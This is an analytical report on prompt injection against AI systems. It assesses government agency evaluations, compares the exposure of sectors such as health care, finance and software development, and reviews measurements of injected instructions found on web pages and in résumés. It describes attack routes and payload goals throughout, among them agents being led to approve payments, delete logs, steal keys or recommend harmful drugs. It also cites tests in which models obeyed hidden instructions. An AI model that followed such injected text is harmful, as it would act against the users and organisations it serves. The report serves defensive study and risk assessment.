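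The new edition covers 8,257 incidents from calendar year 2025. The earlier edition covered 4,875, but the increase is not a growth rate because the two periods overlap. Of the 2025 incidents, 51.3% were distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers overwhelm a website with traffic, and 39.5% involved unauthorised access. Any prompt injection that stole data would probably belong in the second group.

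But ENISA usually does not know how an intruder got in. It identified the method in only 5.2% of the unauthorised-access incidents. The numbers work out roughly as follows:

- 8,257 × 0.395 ≈ 3,260 incidents of unauthorised access
- 3,260 × 0.052 ≈ 170 with a known method of entry
- 170 × 0.604 ≈ 102 of those in which attackers exploited a software vulnerability

That leaves about 3,090 incidents in which the method is unknown. If prompt injection had been the method in ten of the 3,260 incidents, and analysts were as likely to identify it as any other method, the chance that they would miss all ten would be 0.948¹⁰, or about 59%. The true chance would probably be higher, because phishing emails and stolen passwords leave traces that investigators know how to look for, whereas an assistant that follows a hidden instruction acts with its own legitimate access.

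ENISA's data therefore cannot show whether prompt injection is rare or merely unnoticed. They do limit how much it could have contributed to the total, because it cannot account for the denial-of-service attacks that make up half of it, and ransomware gangs had little need for prompt injection while ordinary software flaws and phishing still worked.

### Agents and invented scenarios

The assessment backed by the most agencies is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the national cybersecurity centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand. It treats prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from the language models inside them. For example, an attacker might send a phishing email containing a malicious prompt that makes an email-monitoring agent download malware.

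The agencies sort the risks of AI agents into problems of privilege, design, behaviour, structure and accountability, with no separate category for prompt injection. When CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May, it named privilege escalation, emergent behaviours and accountability gaps, but not prompt injection. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) included prompt injection in a list that also contained deceptive behaviour and failures that spread between connected systems.

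This emphasis makes sense if the main concern is what an attacker can do with an agent. In one scenario, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses it to send the agent carefully worded requests. The agent then changes contracts and approves payments. Its logs look normal because a trusted agent took those actions. The agencies call this a confused deputy. The damage would be the same if the attacker had reached the agent through a sentence in a supplier's email.

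Another scenario shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as prompt injection. A malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, although the insider is outside the privileged IT group. This fits the definition of direct prompt injection because the insider's text made the agent act against its owner's intent. But the request doesn't trick the agent or override any instruction, so most security engineers would probably call this a failure to check who made the request.

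All five scenarios are hypothetical. The agencies describe no real attack on an agent and do not estimate the likelihood of one. They acknowledge that threat intelligence about agents is "still evolving" and that this may leave significant gaps in security. In their view, OWASP's list and MITRE's ATLAS concentrate on weaknesses in language models, while industry reports concentrate on people who misuse AI platforms, so both may miss attacks that are specific to agents. Their criticism of OWASP was already a little out of date, since their own reading list includes OWASP's newer list for agents, but a list of risks does not supply the missing incident data.

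ENISA had noticed the same imbalance in public reporting but took the larger number of reports about misuse as a sign that misuse is more common. The joint guidance took the focus on misuse as a reason to think that reporting is incomplete. Both views have some merit. An AI company can detect a user who repeatedly asks for help with phishing, and several companies publish reports on such users. An instruction hidden in a customer's email is harder to notice, and nobody has a routine duty to publish it. But a gap in reporting is not evidence of hidden attacks, and the joint guidance does not estimate how many there might be.

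The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, though they do not estimate how likely an attack is. They also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities", so some existing deployments already go beyond the advice. The recommendation is best understood as a precaution that limits the damage however likely an attack is. But an organisation cannot use it to judge how much useful automation to give up, because that depends on the likelihood of an attack.

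### Ratings and sources compared

Only one assessment in the table uses a likelihood term for prompt injection itself. Elsewhere, the UK's NCSC judges that attackers will "almost certainly" exploit connected AI systems, but that judgement isn't specific to prompt injection.

| Assessment | Scope and method | Conclusion | Support for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Daily on BSI and ANSSI, August 2025 | Language-model systems; design principles | Indirect injection can leak data, so organisations should not blindly trust outputs | Explanation of how the attack works |
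| Security Affairs on BSI | Companies and public authorities running pre-trained models; technical guidance | Countermeasures raise the cost of attack without guaranteeing immunity | Analysis of attack methods and defences |
| ENISA, October 2025 | EU; 4,875 incidents | Misuse of AI tools is more common than attempts to compromise AI systems | Public reports; researchers' demonstrations |
| GAO, December 2025 | Generative AI in general; policy briefing | No current system is immune to malicious use | NIST's taxonomy; published research on jailbreaks |
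| Center for Internet Security, March 2026 | US state, local, tribal and territorial governments; threat analysis | "Likely an increasing threat" | Open-source reporting; adoption survey; demonstrations |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | Agents in government, critical infrastructure and industry; joint guidance | Agents inherit the weakness; no likelihood given | Hypothetical scenarios |
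| Help Net Security on ENISA, September 2026 | EU; 8,257 incidents | AI applications have become targets | Incidents mainly from open sources; reasoning about access |
| NCSC-IE, 2026 | Irish public bodies; literature review, interviews and survey | Listed first of nine threat types; no score | Published cases; OWASP; a security vendor |

These agencies do not all define the threat the same way, and they write for different readers. A policy briefing needs a likelihood estimate less than an intelligence assessment does, so a row without a score does not mean the agency judged the probability to be low. Because most rows have no score, nobody can average the agencies' views into an official estimate.

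### Where the agencies got their evidence

ENISA's 2025 chapter on AI shows how much an official assessment can depend on companies. Of its 34 footnotes, 30 lead to the websites of companies, most of them security vendors. Of the other four, two lead to news outlets, one to a research paper and one to Europol, the only public body among them. Security vendors often see attacks before anyone else because they monitor their customers' networks, but they also sell protection against those attacks and choose which findings to publish.

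ENISA's account differs in some details from the companies' findings. It lists a technique called "Rules File Backdoor" among the attacks on the AI supply chain that it "observed". The technique is a form of indirect prompt injection that places malicious instructions in the configuration files of AI coding assistants such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Readers could take "observed" to mean that attackers had used the technique, but ENISA's footnote cites an article by Pillar Security, a vendor, about a newly found vulnerability.

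ENISA's sentence about EchoLeak has a similar problem. It cites Aim Security's page on EchoLeak for a critical remote code execution vulnerability in "Langflow or Microsoft 365 Copilot". Remote code execution means an attacker can run programs on someone else's machine, whereas EchoLeak let an attacker steal data. Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, may have had a remote code execution flaw.

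NCSC-IE also used second-hand evidence. It took its types of threat from OWASP's two lists, and cited an article by the security company CrowdStrike for its statement that an injection can help an attacker move through a company's network. It relied on an Indian business news site for EchoLeak and on the OECD's incident database for Bing Chat. It also misdated the Bing Chat leak to 2022, a minor error it would probably have avoided if it had investigated the case itself.

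The agencies also draw on one another and on the same few references. NCSC-IE's bibliography includes guidelines from Singapore and the international guidelines for secure AI development published by the UK's NCSC, which also helped write the joint guidance on agents. That guidance and NCSC-IE both refer readers to OWASP and MITRE, and CIS also cites OWASP's ranking. GAO relies on NIST's taxonomy, which summarises published research. Several agencies can therefore repeat OWASP's first-place ranking of prompt injection without adding evidence for it.

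This overlap is less of a problem for claims about how prompt injection works. Researchers at different companies have found indirect injections in products from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and the makers fixed the reported flaws. An agency that cites those findings is repeating something others have tested. No comparable independent counts support the claims about how often real attackers use the technique.

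Some of the agencies may know more than they publish. NSA and the Australian Signals Directorate are intelligence agencies and could have seen attacks that they cannot describe without revealing how they learned of them. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though, because the joint guidance calls the field's threat intelligence immature and asks organisations to start collecting data on attackers and their techniques and share it with governments. Agencies with plentiful intelligence about attacks on AI agents would have less reason to describe it that way.

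Public bodies have made a few first-hand observations. ENISA receives anonymised incident reports from EU member states and companies in its partnership programme, but does not publish separate figures for prompt injection. CISA recorded in June 2025 that it knew of no exploitation of EchoLeak. The clearest observations come from the courts in Brazil and Connecticut that found hidden text in filings.

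Those filings came from lawyers and a litigant who wanted to win ordinary cases. Like the dishonest job applicant, they fit none of NCSC-IE's categories of outside attackers, and a security agency that looks only for professional attackers could easily overlook them.

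## Which sectors are judged most exposed?

No government agency or regulator appears to have ranked sectors by their exposure to prompt injection. Official warnings tend to concern the sector the issuing body serves. The Center for Internet Security wrote for US state and local governments, Ireland's NCSC (2026) for the Irish public sector, and FINRA for brokerage firms. None compared its sector with others.

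In the United States, federal policy assigns each critical infrastructure sector a lead agency, which had to submit an initial assessment of the sector's AI risks by January 2024. GAO found that none of the assessments fully addressed the six activities it considers the foundation for assessing and reducing those risks. Because the assessments are incomplete and come from different agencies, they are a poor basis for ranking sectors by exposure.

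The UK government commissioned a broader study from Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University, *Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but it sorts risks by stage of an AI system's life, from design to maintenance, rather than by sector. The researchers also interviewed five clients in insurance, banking and media, some of whom did not know that their organisations used AI.

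General rankings of cyberattacks by sector don't show which sectors are most exposed to prompt injection, because they mostly count other attacks. In ENISA's data, for example, denial-of-service attacks are the most common type of incident. A ranking based on such data would largely reflect how often each sector faces those attacks, and a sector could rank first without using a language model.

A comparison of sectors therefore has to start from adoption, which determines how many systems there are to attack, and exposure, which depends on how much untrusted content those systems read and what they are allowed to do. A low value on one factor can offset a high value on another. For example, an agent that can pay invoices but reads only the company's own ledger gives outsiders few ways to inject instructions.

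### State and local government

The best-known adoption figure for government, the 82% that the Center for Internet Security cites (up from 53% a year earlier), comes from a question in NASCIO's *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025) that covered only employees in the organisation of the state's chief information officer (CIO). Technology staff may well take up new tools sooner than caseworkers or prison officers, so the figure is weak evidence about the rest of state government.

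Much of this use was also experimental. While 90% of the CIOs reported pilot projects, only 25% had dedicated funding. Most uses were internal, such as drafting policy documents, summarising legislation and writing code. Outsiders have little opportunity to insert malicious instructions when staff ask a chatbot to improve their own memos.

Some uses are riskier. A few states use generative AI to analyse suppliers' bids, and bidders have the same motive as job applicants to hide text in their submissions. States have also begun offering public chatbots for licences, permits and benefits. NASCIO programme director Amy Glasscock expects more of this, according to the organisation's *New Report Reveals How GenAI Can Elevate Citizen Experience in State Government*.

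Deployments are growing quickly. Sofi (2026), in *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance*, reports that New York decided in April 2026 to extend an assistant based on Google's Gemini from 1,200 pilot users to more than 100,000 state employees. According to Help Net Security, the Center for Internet Security warns that generative AI tools often have privileged access to systems and data, and that an injection can persist in an agent's stored data from one session to the next.

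StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reports that many of the states' new AI leadership roles lack staff, funding and authority. Local government may be weaker still. Deloitte and NASCIO (2026) found that 63% of state security chiefs were "not very confident" that local governments and public colleges could protect public data, up from 35% in 2022. That question was about security in general, but an office that struggles with ordinary security is unlikely to do better with prompt injection.

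Weaker AI governance does not always coincide with more reported security incidents. MeriTalk's *Survey Finds AI Governance Gaps Across Federal, State, and Local Governments* covers a poll of 810 public-sector IT staff in the US and UK, paid for by the software company SolarWinds. Only 19% of state and local respondents said their organisation actively enforced an AI governance framework, compared with 43% of federal respondents. Yet 58% of federal respondents reported a rise in AI-related security incidents, compared with 37% of state and local respondents. Federal bodies were adopting AI more aggressively and may also be better at noticing problems. The "AI-related" category is too broad to show whether any incidents involved prompt injection.

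The worst plausible outcome for a state is a prompt injection in a system that handles benefits. A doctored document could make an agent disclose other claimants' records or approve false claims.

### Finance

FINRA's prompt injection guidance, published on 6 March 2026, divides brokerage firms by size. Small firms usually buy a finished product and rely on the vendor to secure it. Midsize firms connect generative AI to several business units, so an injection could expose customer data, interfere with compliance monitoring or reveal the firm's strategies. Large firms may connect generative AI to customer databases and trading systems, where one weakness could expose far more data. FINRA considers the risk serious for all three groups and does not rank them.

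FINRA infers these risks from how firms use the technology and cites no attacks or losses. Its other warnings suggest that its members have had more pressing problems. FINRA's *Guidance* page lists nine alerts about cyber threats between 16 March and 23 November 2026. They cover software flaws, phishing, breaches at suppliers and attackers who use AI as a tool, but none of the nine summaries mentions prompt injection.

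FINRA found that brokerage firms most commonly used generative AI to summarise unstructured documents and extract information from them, according to InvestmentNews' *What wealth firms should take away from FINRA's new Gen AI focus*. Some of those documents are bound to come from customers and other outsiders. Even a payment can carry text, as the test at Bunq showed with a two-cent transfer.

AI agents in financial services have lower privileges so far. Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks and Use Cases for Agentic AI* describes firms in January 2026 as only beginning to experiment with agents that work across several systems. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA asks firms considering agents to think about human oversight, access monitoring and limits on what an agent may do (Mayer Brown (2025) reproduces the list). The US Treasury has also worked with industry on a framework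 for managing AI risk in financial services, which Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* summarises.

InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* warns that prompt-injected agents with wide access could cause "catastrophic leaks" of sensitive information, though that description is the outlet's, not FINRA's. An agent authorized to trade or make payments could also move customers' money, which would be harder to reverse than the Grok transfer if the recipient refused to cooperate.

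### Health care

Health care has the most direct evidence, from clinical tests, that an injection could injure someone. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. Partway through, they added hidden instructions to the patient's message. In 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), the model then recommended the unsafe or unsuitable treatment that the instructions promoted, compared with 4 of 108 without an injection.

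The researchers then tried one of the most dangerous scenarios on three leading models of 2025. In 14 of 15 conversations, the model recommended thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient.

Lee and colleagues report a success rate of 33 out of 36 for treatments with extremely high potential for harm. Their list of scenarios implies 42 out of 45 instead, so they seem to have swapped the results for their two most harmful categories. Correcting this only raises the rate from 91.7% to 93.3%.

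How the instructions reached the model matters more. The test on leading models simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that altered messages before they were sent. An attacker with that much control could probably also change the answer on the patient's screen without manipulating the model. The high success rate is therefore good evidence that the models were susceptible, but not that strangers could easily reach them.

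In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic route by hiding instructions in hospital discharge letters and medical images, then asking Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to interpret them. One attack told the model to leave out illnesses. In one example, the normal summary named a kidney cancer, while the manipulated summary offered only general reassurance. Two physicians reviewed a sample of the answers and flagged almost none of those from this attack.

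A doctor who also read the original letter might notice that the summary left out the cancer, but people use summaries so they don't have to read the original. A second attack promoted the blood-pressure drug nifedipine. The model recommended it in 85 of 100 tests with injected letters and in none of the tests without a prompt injection.

Prompt injections can reach a hospital's AI systems in many ways. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points to clinical notes that a record system imports from elsewhere. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) adds the reference material that medical tools retrieve to support their answers, where an injection can look like ordinary clinical language.

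Goh and colleagues argue that the potential harm grows as a model gets more permission to change records. They would let a discharge assistant prepare changes to a patient's medication but have a clinician approve them. The worst plausible outcome is a death from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Even a model that only gives advice could contribute to such a death if the doctor or patient trusts it.

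### Law and recruitment

Lawyers who use AI are exposed to prompt injection because they routinely read documents written by their opponents. Some litigants have tried to exploit this by hiding text in Brazilian and American court filings. Courts are also exposed if they use AI to read filings, as Brazil's labour courts do.

According to a commentary on Mondaq, an injected instruction might make a legal team's review tool exclude key evidence or disclose a settlement figure. It might also make the tool miss a confidential communication between lawyer and client, which would then go to the other side. That disclosure could waive legal privilege, the client's right to keep such communications secret, for all communications on the same subject.

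The commentary's two main cases do not fully support the dangers it lists, and neither involved a law firm. In the first, Codewall, a security startup, broke into a consulting firm's AI platform. Mondaq presents this as a prompt injection but attributes the break-in to flaws in the platform's programming interfaces and to SQL injection. In the second, called Claudy Day, Oasis Security demonstrated how an attacker could silently copy a Claude user's conversation history.

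The worst plausible outcome for a court is a judgment based on a manipulated summary. A judge who reads the filing could prevent that, as happened in Connecticut.

In recruitment, applicants also have a motive to manipulate the result, since they all want a favourable answer. It is harder to establish how widely employers use AI to read CVs. NEOGOV (2026), which sells personnel software to governments, surveyed more than 4,200 people in US city, county and state government and found that 21% of agencies actively used AI. The most common uses were data analysis, internal communications and automating workflows, which don't necessarily involve reading CVs. Private employers may also use AI differently.

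A screening tool that only produces scores has few privileges, so the worst plausible outcome is that an unqualified person gets a safety-critical job.

### Software development

Coding agents read a lot of text from strangers and can act on it immediately. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that can run any command on an isolated computer. The researchers planted instructions in places a developer's agent would normally read, including source files, configuration files, file names and the output of other programs. The attackers' goals included stealing access keys, creating administrator accounts and adding unverified programs to a project.

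Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of tests on average across 19 models, with rates for individual models ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. The agents had only a simple set of controls, so the figures do not apply directly to commercial products such as Claude Code or Codex.

Software development would deserve a high ranking even without those figures, because researchers have repeatedly broken into coding products on the market. A single successful attack can also spread further there than in any other sector. In the worst plausible case, one developer's agent adds malware to a program that thousands or millions of people install. The break-in at Cline gave an attacker the access to do this.

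### Critical infrastructure and defence

Agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence, according to the joint guidance from Australia and its partners. But the exposure of a power station or waterworks depends on where it uses a language model.

Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment. An attacker could hide an instruction in the suppliers' manuals and maintenance reports that an assistant reads, but not in the input of a model that receives only numbers from a pump's sensors. The assistant becomes dangerous if its output can change how the pump runs without an engineer's approval, in which case the worst plausible outcome is an interruption to power or water supplies.

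Military use of language models is already widespread, mainly for office work. Jamison (2026) reports in *Google Public Sector Survey Highlights AI Usage, Barriers Across Federal Agencies* that the Pentagon has made Gemini available to more than three million civilian and military users for tasks such as drafting messages and summarising policy. Of 250 federal IT leaders and influencers surveyed, 54% used AI to automate document and data processing.

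Liav Caspi, a former member of an Israeli military cyberwarfare unit, told Defense News that a chatbot compromised by prompt injection is "like having a spy in your ranks". It could copy files, delete records or bias decisions. Caspi co-founded a security company that found a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. The article's evidence is from demonstrations on commercial products, not attacks on military systems.

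The same article reports that Andre Slonopas, a member of the Virginia Army National Guard, was confident in the Army's defensive AI tools but less confident in those of nuclear plants and manufacturers in poorer areas. He described an exercise in which an AI attacker defeated the human defenders of a simulated network. The exercise is a reason to worry about utilities' security, but it did not test whether a utility's own AI would follow a hidden instruction, because the AI was the attacker.

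### The sectors compared

The table below combines this evidence and is not an official ranking. Its ratings are rough judgements about typical systems, and individual organisations will differ.

| Sector | Adoption of generative AI | Untrusted content read | Privileges granted | Worst plausible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | High; also common inside other sectors | High: packages, bug reports, web pages | High: agents run commands | Malware in widely used software |
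| Law and courts | Uneven; wide in Brazil's labour courts | High: documents from opponents | Low to medium | Loss of legal privilege; a manipulated judgment |
| Health care | Growing | Medium to high: imported notes, letters, images | Low for advice; high if a model can change records | Death from a missed diagnosis or wrong drug |
| Finance | Medium; agents still experimental | Medium: customers' documents, payment references | Medium and rising | Mass leak of customer data; stolen funds |
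| State and local government | Wide in central IT offices, but many projects are pilots | Low to medium; rising with public chatbots | Medium | Leaked records; false benefit claims |
| Recruitment | 21% of US public agencies surveyed by NEOGOV use AI for some purpose | High: applicants' files | Low | An unqualified person in a sensitive job |
| Critical infrastructure and defence | Wide for Pentagon office work; uncertain in control systems | Low for sensor data; medium for office assistants | Usually low; potentially very high | Interrupted essential services; stolen military files |

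Only software development rates high on all three factors. Coding agents were also the most common type in the reports that Wang and colleagues collected, although that may be because researchers test the tools they use themselves. The order of the other rows is much less certain. For example, someone who cared most about loss of life would put health care and infrastructure above law.

### Does the application matter more than the sector?

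In its exposure to prompt injection, a bank's coding agent is more like a hospital's than like a chatbot that explains the bank's opening hours. NASCIO and FINRA both list writing code among common uses of generative AI, so government and finance share the exposure of software development. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, considers agents that deal with public channels more exposed to untrusted input than agents that work inside an organisation, a distinction that also applies across sectors.

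The best experimental comparison comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. They built working copies of services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack and tested eight combinations of model and agent software in 14 domains. Some of the domains are kinds of task rather than sectors. In 1,998 of the tests, the user made an ordinary request and a third party had planted the attack.

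The four domains below are the closest to the sectors in the previous table. The averages weight the eight agents equally.

| Domain | Lowest attack success rate | Highest attack success rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 7.1% | 60.0% | 34% |
| Code | 7.9% | 79.3% | 47% |
| Medical | 19.1% | 65.9% | 48% |
| Legal | 26.6% | 76.6% | 53% |

Average attack success rates differ between domains by at most 19 percentage points, but within each domain the best and worst agents differ by at least 46 points. The agent an organisation uses is therefore a better predictor of whether an attack would work than the sector it is in. The software around the model matters too. In finance, attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 40.4% of the time in OpenAI's agent software and 26.2% in OpenClaw.

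The kind of task also made a larger difference than the sector. Averaged across the eight agents, attacks succeeded in about 10% of tests on research tasks, 31% on web browsing and 47% on coding. Chen and colleagues found that email, chat and calendar services were more susceptible than payment and travel-booking services, where agents often ignored even obvious injections. But Google's agent software had its highest failure rate, 84.2%, in travel.

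For these tests, the researchers chose attacks that had already worked against another agent and used different attacks in each domain, so the finance attacks may simply have been harder to carry out. The attacker's text was also in place from the start of every test, so the rates measure how susceptible an agent is once an injection reaches it, not how often that would happen in a real bank or hospital.

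The sector still matters because it affects both how likely an attack is and how much harm it can do. A summarising tool is more likely to encounter a hidden instruction in a law firm, where opponents supply the documents, than in an office that reads only its own reports, and an omission from a medical summary can lead to a patient's death. But a regulator that wants to know which of its firms are most exposed will learn more from what each system reads and can do than from its sector. FINRA's guidance partly takes this approach, because its division by firm size is largely a division by how deeply firms connect AI to their other systems.

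## How often is prompt injection attempted outside the laboratory?

Researchers have found injected instructions on about eight web pages per million and in roughly seven résumés per 10,000. Most of the instructions on web pages are meant to make AI systems produce nonsense or stay away, and very few are meant to steal anything. These are counts of attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Nobody has published a comparable count for email or private documents.

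### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest count. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as different ways of telling a model to disregard its instructions. Their sample covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, where a host is roughly one website.

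The software found 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Khodayari and colleagues grouped similar matches and reviewed them to decide whether each text was addressed to an AI system or only discussed such instructions. They confirmed 12,075 injections, or 43% of the matches, on 9,676 pages:

9,676 ÷ 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8 pages per million

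Those pages belong to 285 hosts, about one in 87,000. A site owner who adds an instruction to a page template repeats it on every page that uses the template. One request for a story, always worded the same way, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. The number of hosts is therefore a better guide than the number of pages to how many site owners do this, although a job board counts as one host even if many advertisers post there.

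Khodayari and colleagues also used Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The extra cases can't improve the estimate of eight per million, because the researchers retrieved only pages that already matched their phrases.

The same wording, which tells the model to repeat a fixed text forever, appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts. A particular custom HTTP header, which a web server sends before the page and browsers do not display, carries an instruction on 1,017 hosts. The close match suggests that one operator or one piece of software may be responsible for about half the hosts in the collection.

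Site operators wrote about 81% of the 12,075 injections in Common Crawl. Another 18% came from people who publish on someone else's platform, for example by posting a job advertisement. Only 220 were in comments or other contributions from visitors. This was the least common source, although many researchers' demonstrations depend on a stranger planting text on a site that the victim trusts.

### What the instructions ask for

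Khodayari and colleagues sorted the 15,387 injections by purpose. Some had more than one purpose, so the numbers below add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by asking for nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content, mostly personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Change the task for an unclear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
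| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine asked for the system prompt and four sought other secrets. Another 157 injections, counted as disruption, contained commands to do things such as delete a database.

Thousands of the injections are defensive. A website owner might instruct any AI that fills in the sign-up form to include a certain word, so that the owner can spot automated sign-ups. This still counts as prompt injection, because it changes what the AI does against its user's wishes. But the owner is trying to control access to their own site, not to commit the theft or fraud that security agencies warn about.

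Disruptive injections often seem to serve a defensive purpose, although the researchers class them as offensive. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,864 had disruptive injections and 1,795 had protective ones, so at least 1,617 had both. A site owner who doesn't want AI companies to collect personal data may well try to feed their software rubbish. Whatever the motive, a company whose agent reads the page gets a spoiled summary.

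### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They picked 100 with different wordings and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four versions: plain text, the page's HTML, the full server response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers checked all 5,200 outputs by hand.

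The models followed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6%. Small models did so in 4.2% of their trials, and closed models such as OpenAI's GPT in 0.6%. Plain text was the riskiest version, at 3.9% across all models and 8% for the small ones. The rate was 1.1% for both HTML and snapshots, and 0.2% for full responses. Plain text lacks the clues that an instruction was hidden, such as the code that made it invisible, so the model is more likely to treat the instruction as part of the page.

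These rates are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, about a fifth of the HTML trials and a quarter of the full-response trials ended in an error, usually because the input was too long for the model, and an error is not evidence that the model resisted the attack. Second, only the full response includes HTTP headers, so an injection in a header could not reach the model in the other three versions. The success rate among injections that a model received may therefore be higher than 1.6%.

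In six trials, the model warned about the injection and then followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

Multiplying the two results gives a rough idea of the everyday risk. If someone had a model summarise random pages from the archive, it would obey an injection about once in every eight million pages:

(8 ÷ 1,000,000) × 0.016 ≈ 1 in 8 million

Agents do not read web pages at random, and Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites, which would reduce the risk for an ordinary user. But attackers can draw agents to a page. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler. One used fake software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other used a fake cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers manipulated search results so that their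 pages ranked highly, and hid instructions in parts of the pages that people do not see.

The trials also gave the models no tools and so could measure only whether a summary changed. Most of the injections were crude, and researchers who select attacks for effectiveness report much higher success rates.

### Is the number rising?

Google published its own study of Common Crawl in April 2026. It also searched for typical phrases first, then used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match and had people review the results.

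Most of the injections found were harmless or self-interested. They included pranks, requests to add context to summaries, and instructions to recommend one business over its competitors. One was meant to send AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. A small number were malicious. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* reports that some were instructions to collect credentials and email them to an address, while others were instructions to delete the user's files.

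Google judged that one attempt at data theft was a website author's experiment and that the file-deletion commands were unlikely to work. It saw little use of the more advanced data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025. If criminals were widely copying those techniques onto public web pages, a search like this should have found more signs of it.

Google also repeated its scan on several editions of the archive and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not give the number of cases for either month, so the rise is hard to interpret. A rise from 25 cases to 33 could easily be chance, but a rise from 250 to 330 would be hard to attribute to chance. The editions range from two to three billion pages, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for their size. Even a large rise might come from a few sites that copied one instruction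 across many pages.

Google expects attempts to become more common and more sophisticated because AI systems can now do more, which makes them more valuable targets, and because attackers are using AI to automate their own work. These are sensible reasons, and they support the forecast better than the 32% does.

Khodayari and colleagues studied change over time by retrieving older copies of the pages on which they had found injections in October 2025. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already had an injection. The share was 77.3% for copies from six months earlier and 93.1% for copies from three months earlier.

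The steady rise in these figures does not show that injections became more common, because the researchers started with pages that had an injection in October 2025 and so could not count pages that had lost one earlier. Such losses are common. About a third of the injections in the visible structure of web pages had disappeared by January 2026, although some of those sites may have shown different content to the researchers' automated browser. The older copies do show that many injections last for a year or more.

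### What security companies have seen

Security companies describe the same kind of material in more alarming terms. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, uses data from the company's security products and concludes that attackers have "actively weaponized" indirect prompt injection.

Unit 42's best evidence is a scam page for "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 separate attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it. The scammers hid the instructions in many ways, including zero-size text, text positioned off the screen and code that assembled the message only after the page had loaded. They clearly wanted to make money and put some work into the attack, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad reviewer in actual use.

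Unit 42 also reports what attackers wanted. The most common goal was irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 does not give a total, so the percentages can't be converted into numbers of pages.

Unit 42 rates the severity of each attempt by its intent, because it has little information about which attempts succeed. A line on a web page that tells an AI to delete its database is therefore "critical", even if no AI that reads the page has a database to delete. This is a reasonable way to rank what attackers want, but a large number of "critical" attempts does not imply much actual danger.

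Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten payloads that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites by searching for four common phrases. One was an instruction for an AI to send $5,000 through PayPal. The website containing it is also among Unit 42's twelve cases, so adding the two collections would count it twice.

Some of the ten have more innocent explanations than the ones Sewani gives. Sewani classifies one as an attempt to steal a secret access key, but the same text tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest. Its author may have been trying to stop contestants from using AI to solve a puzzle. In another, a site invokes copyright to stop AI systems from answering questions about its content and asks for a poem about corn instead. Sewani calls this denial of service, while Khodayari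 and colleagues would probably have counted it as content protection.

Sewani also argues that identical wording on several sites points to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more reuse, with 54 templates covering 95% of their cases, but they do not regard it as proof of coordination. People copying jokes and tricks from each other could produce the same pattern. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

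Unit 42's own article shows how hard these texts are to classify. It begins with a notice to AI agents that the examples are educational and should not be followed. The notice is an instruction to an AI on a web page, but its purpose is to protect the reader.

### Hidden text in résumés

Job applicants have a stronger motive for prompt injection than most website owners, and they use hidden text far more often. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, dating from 2019 to late 2025.

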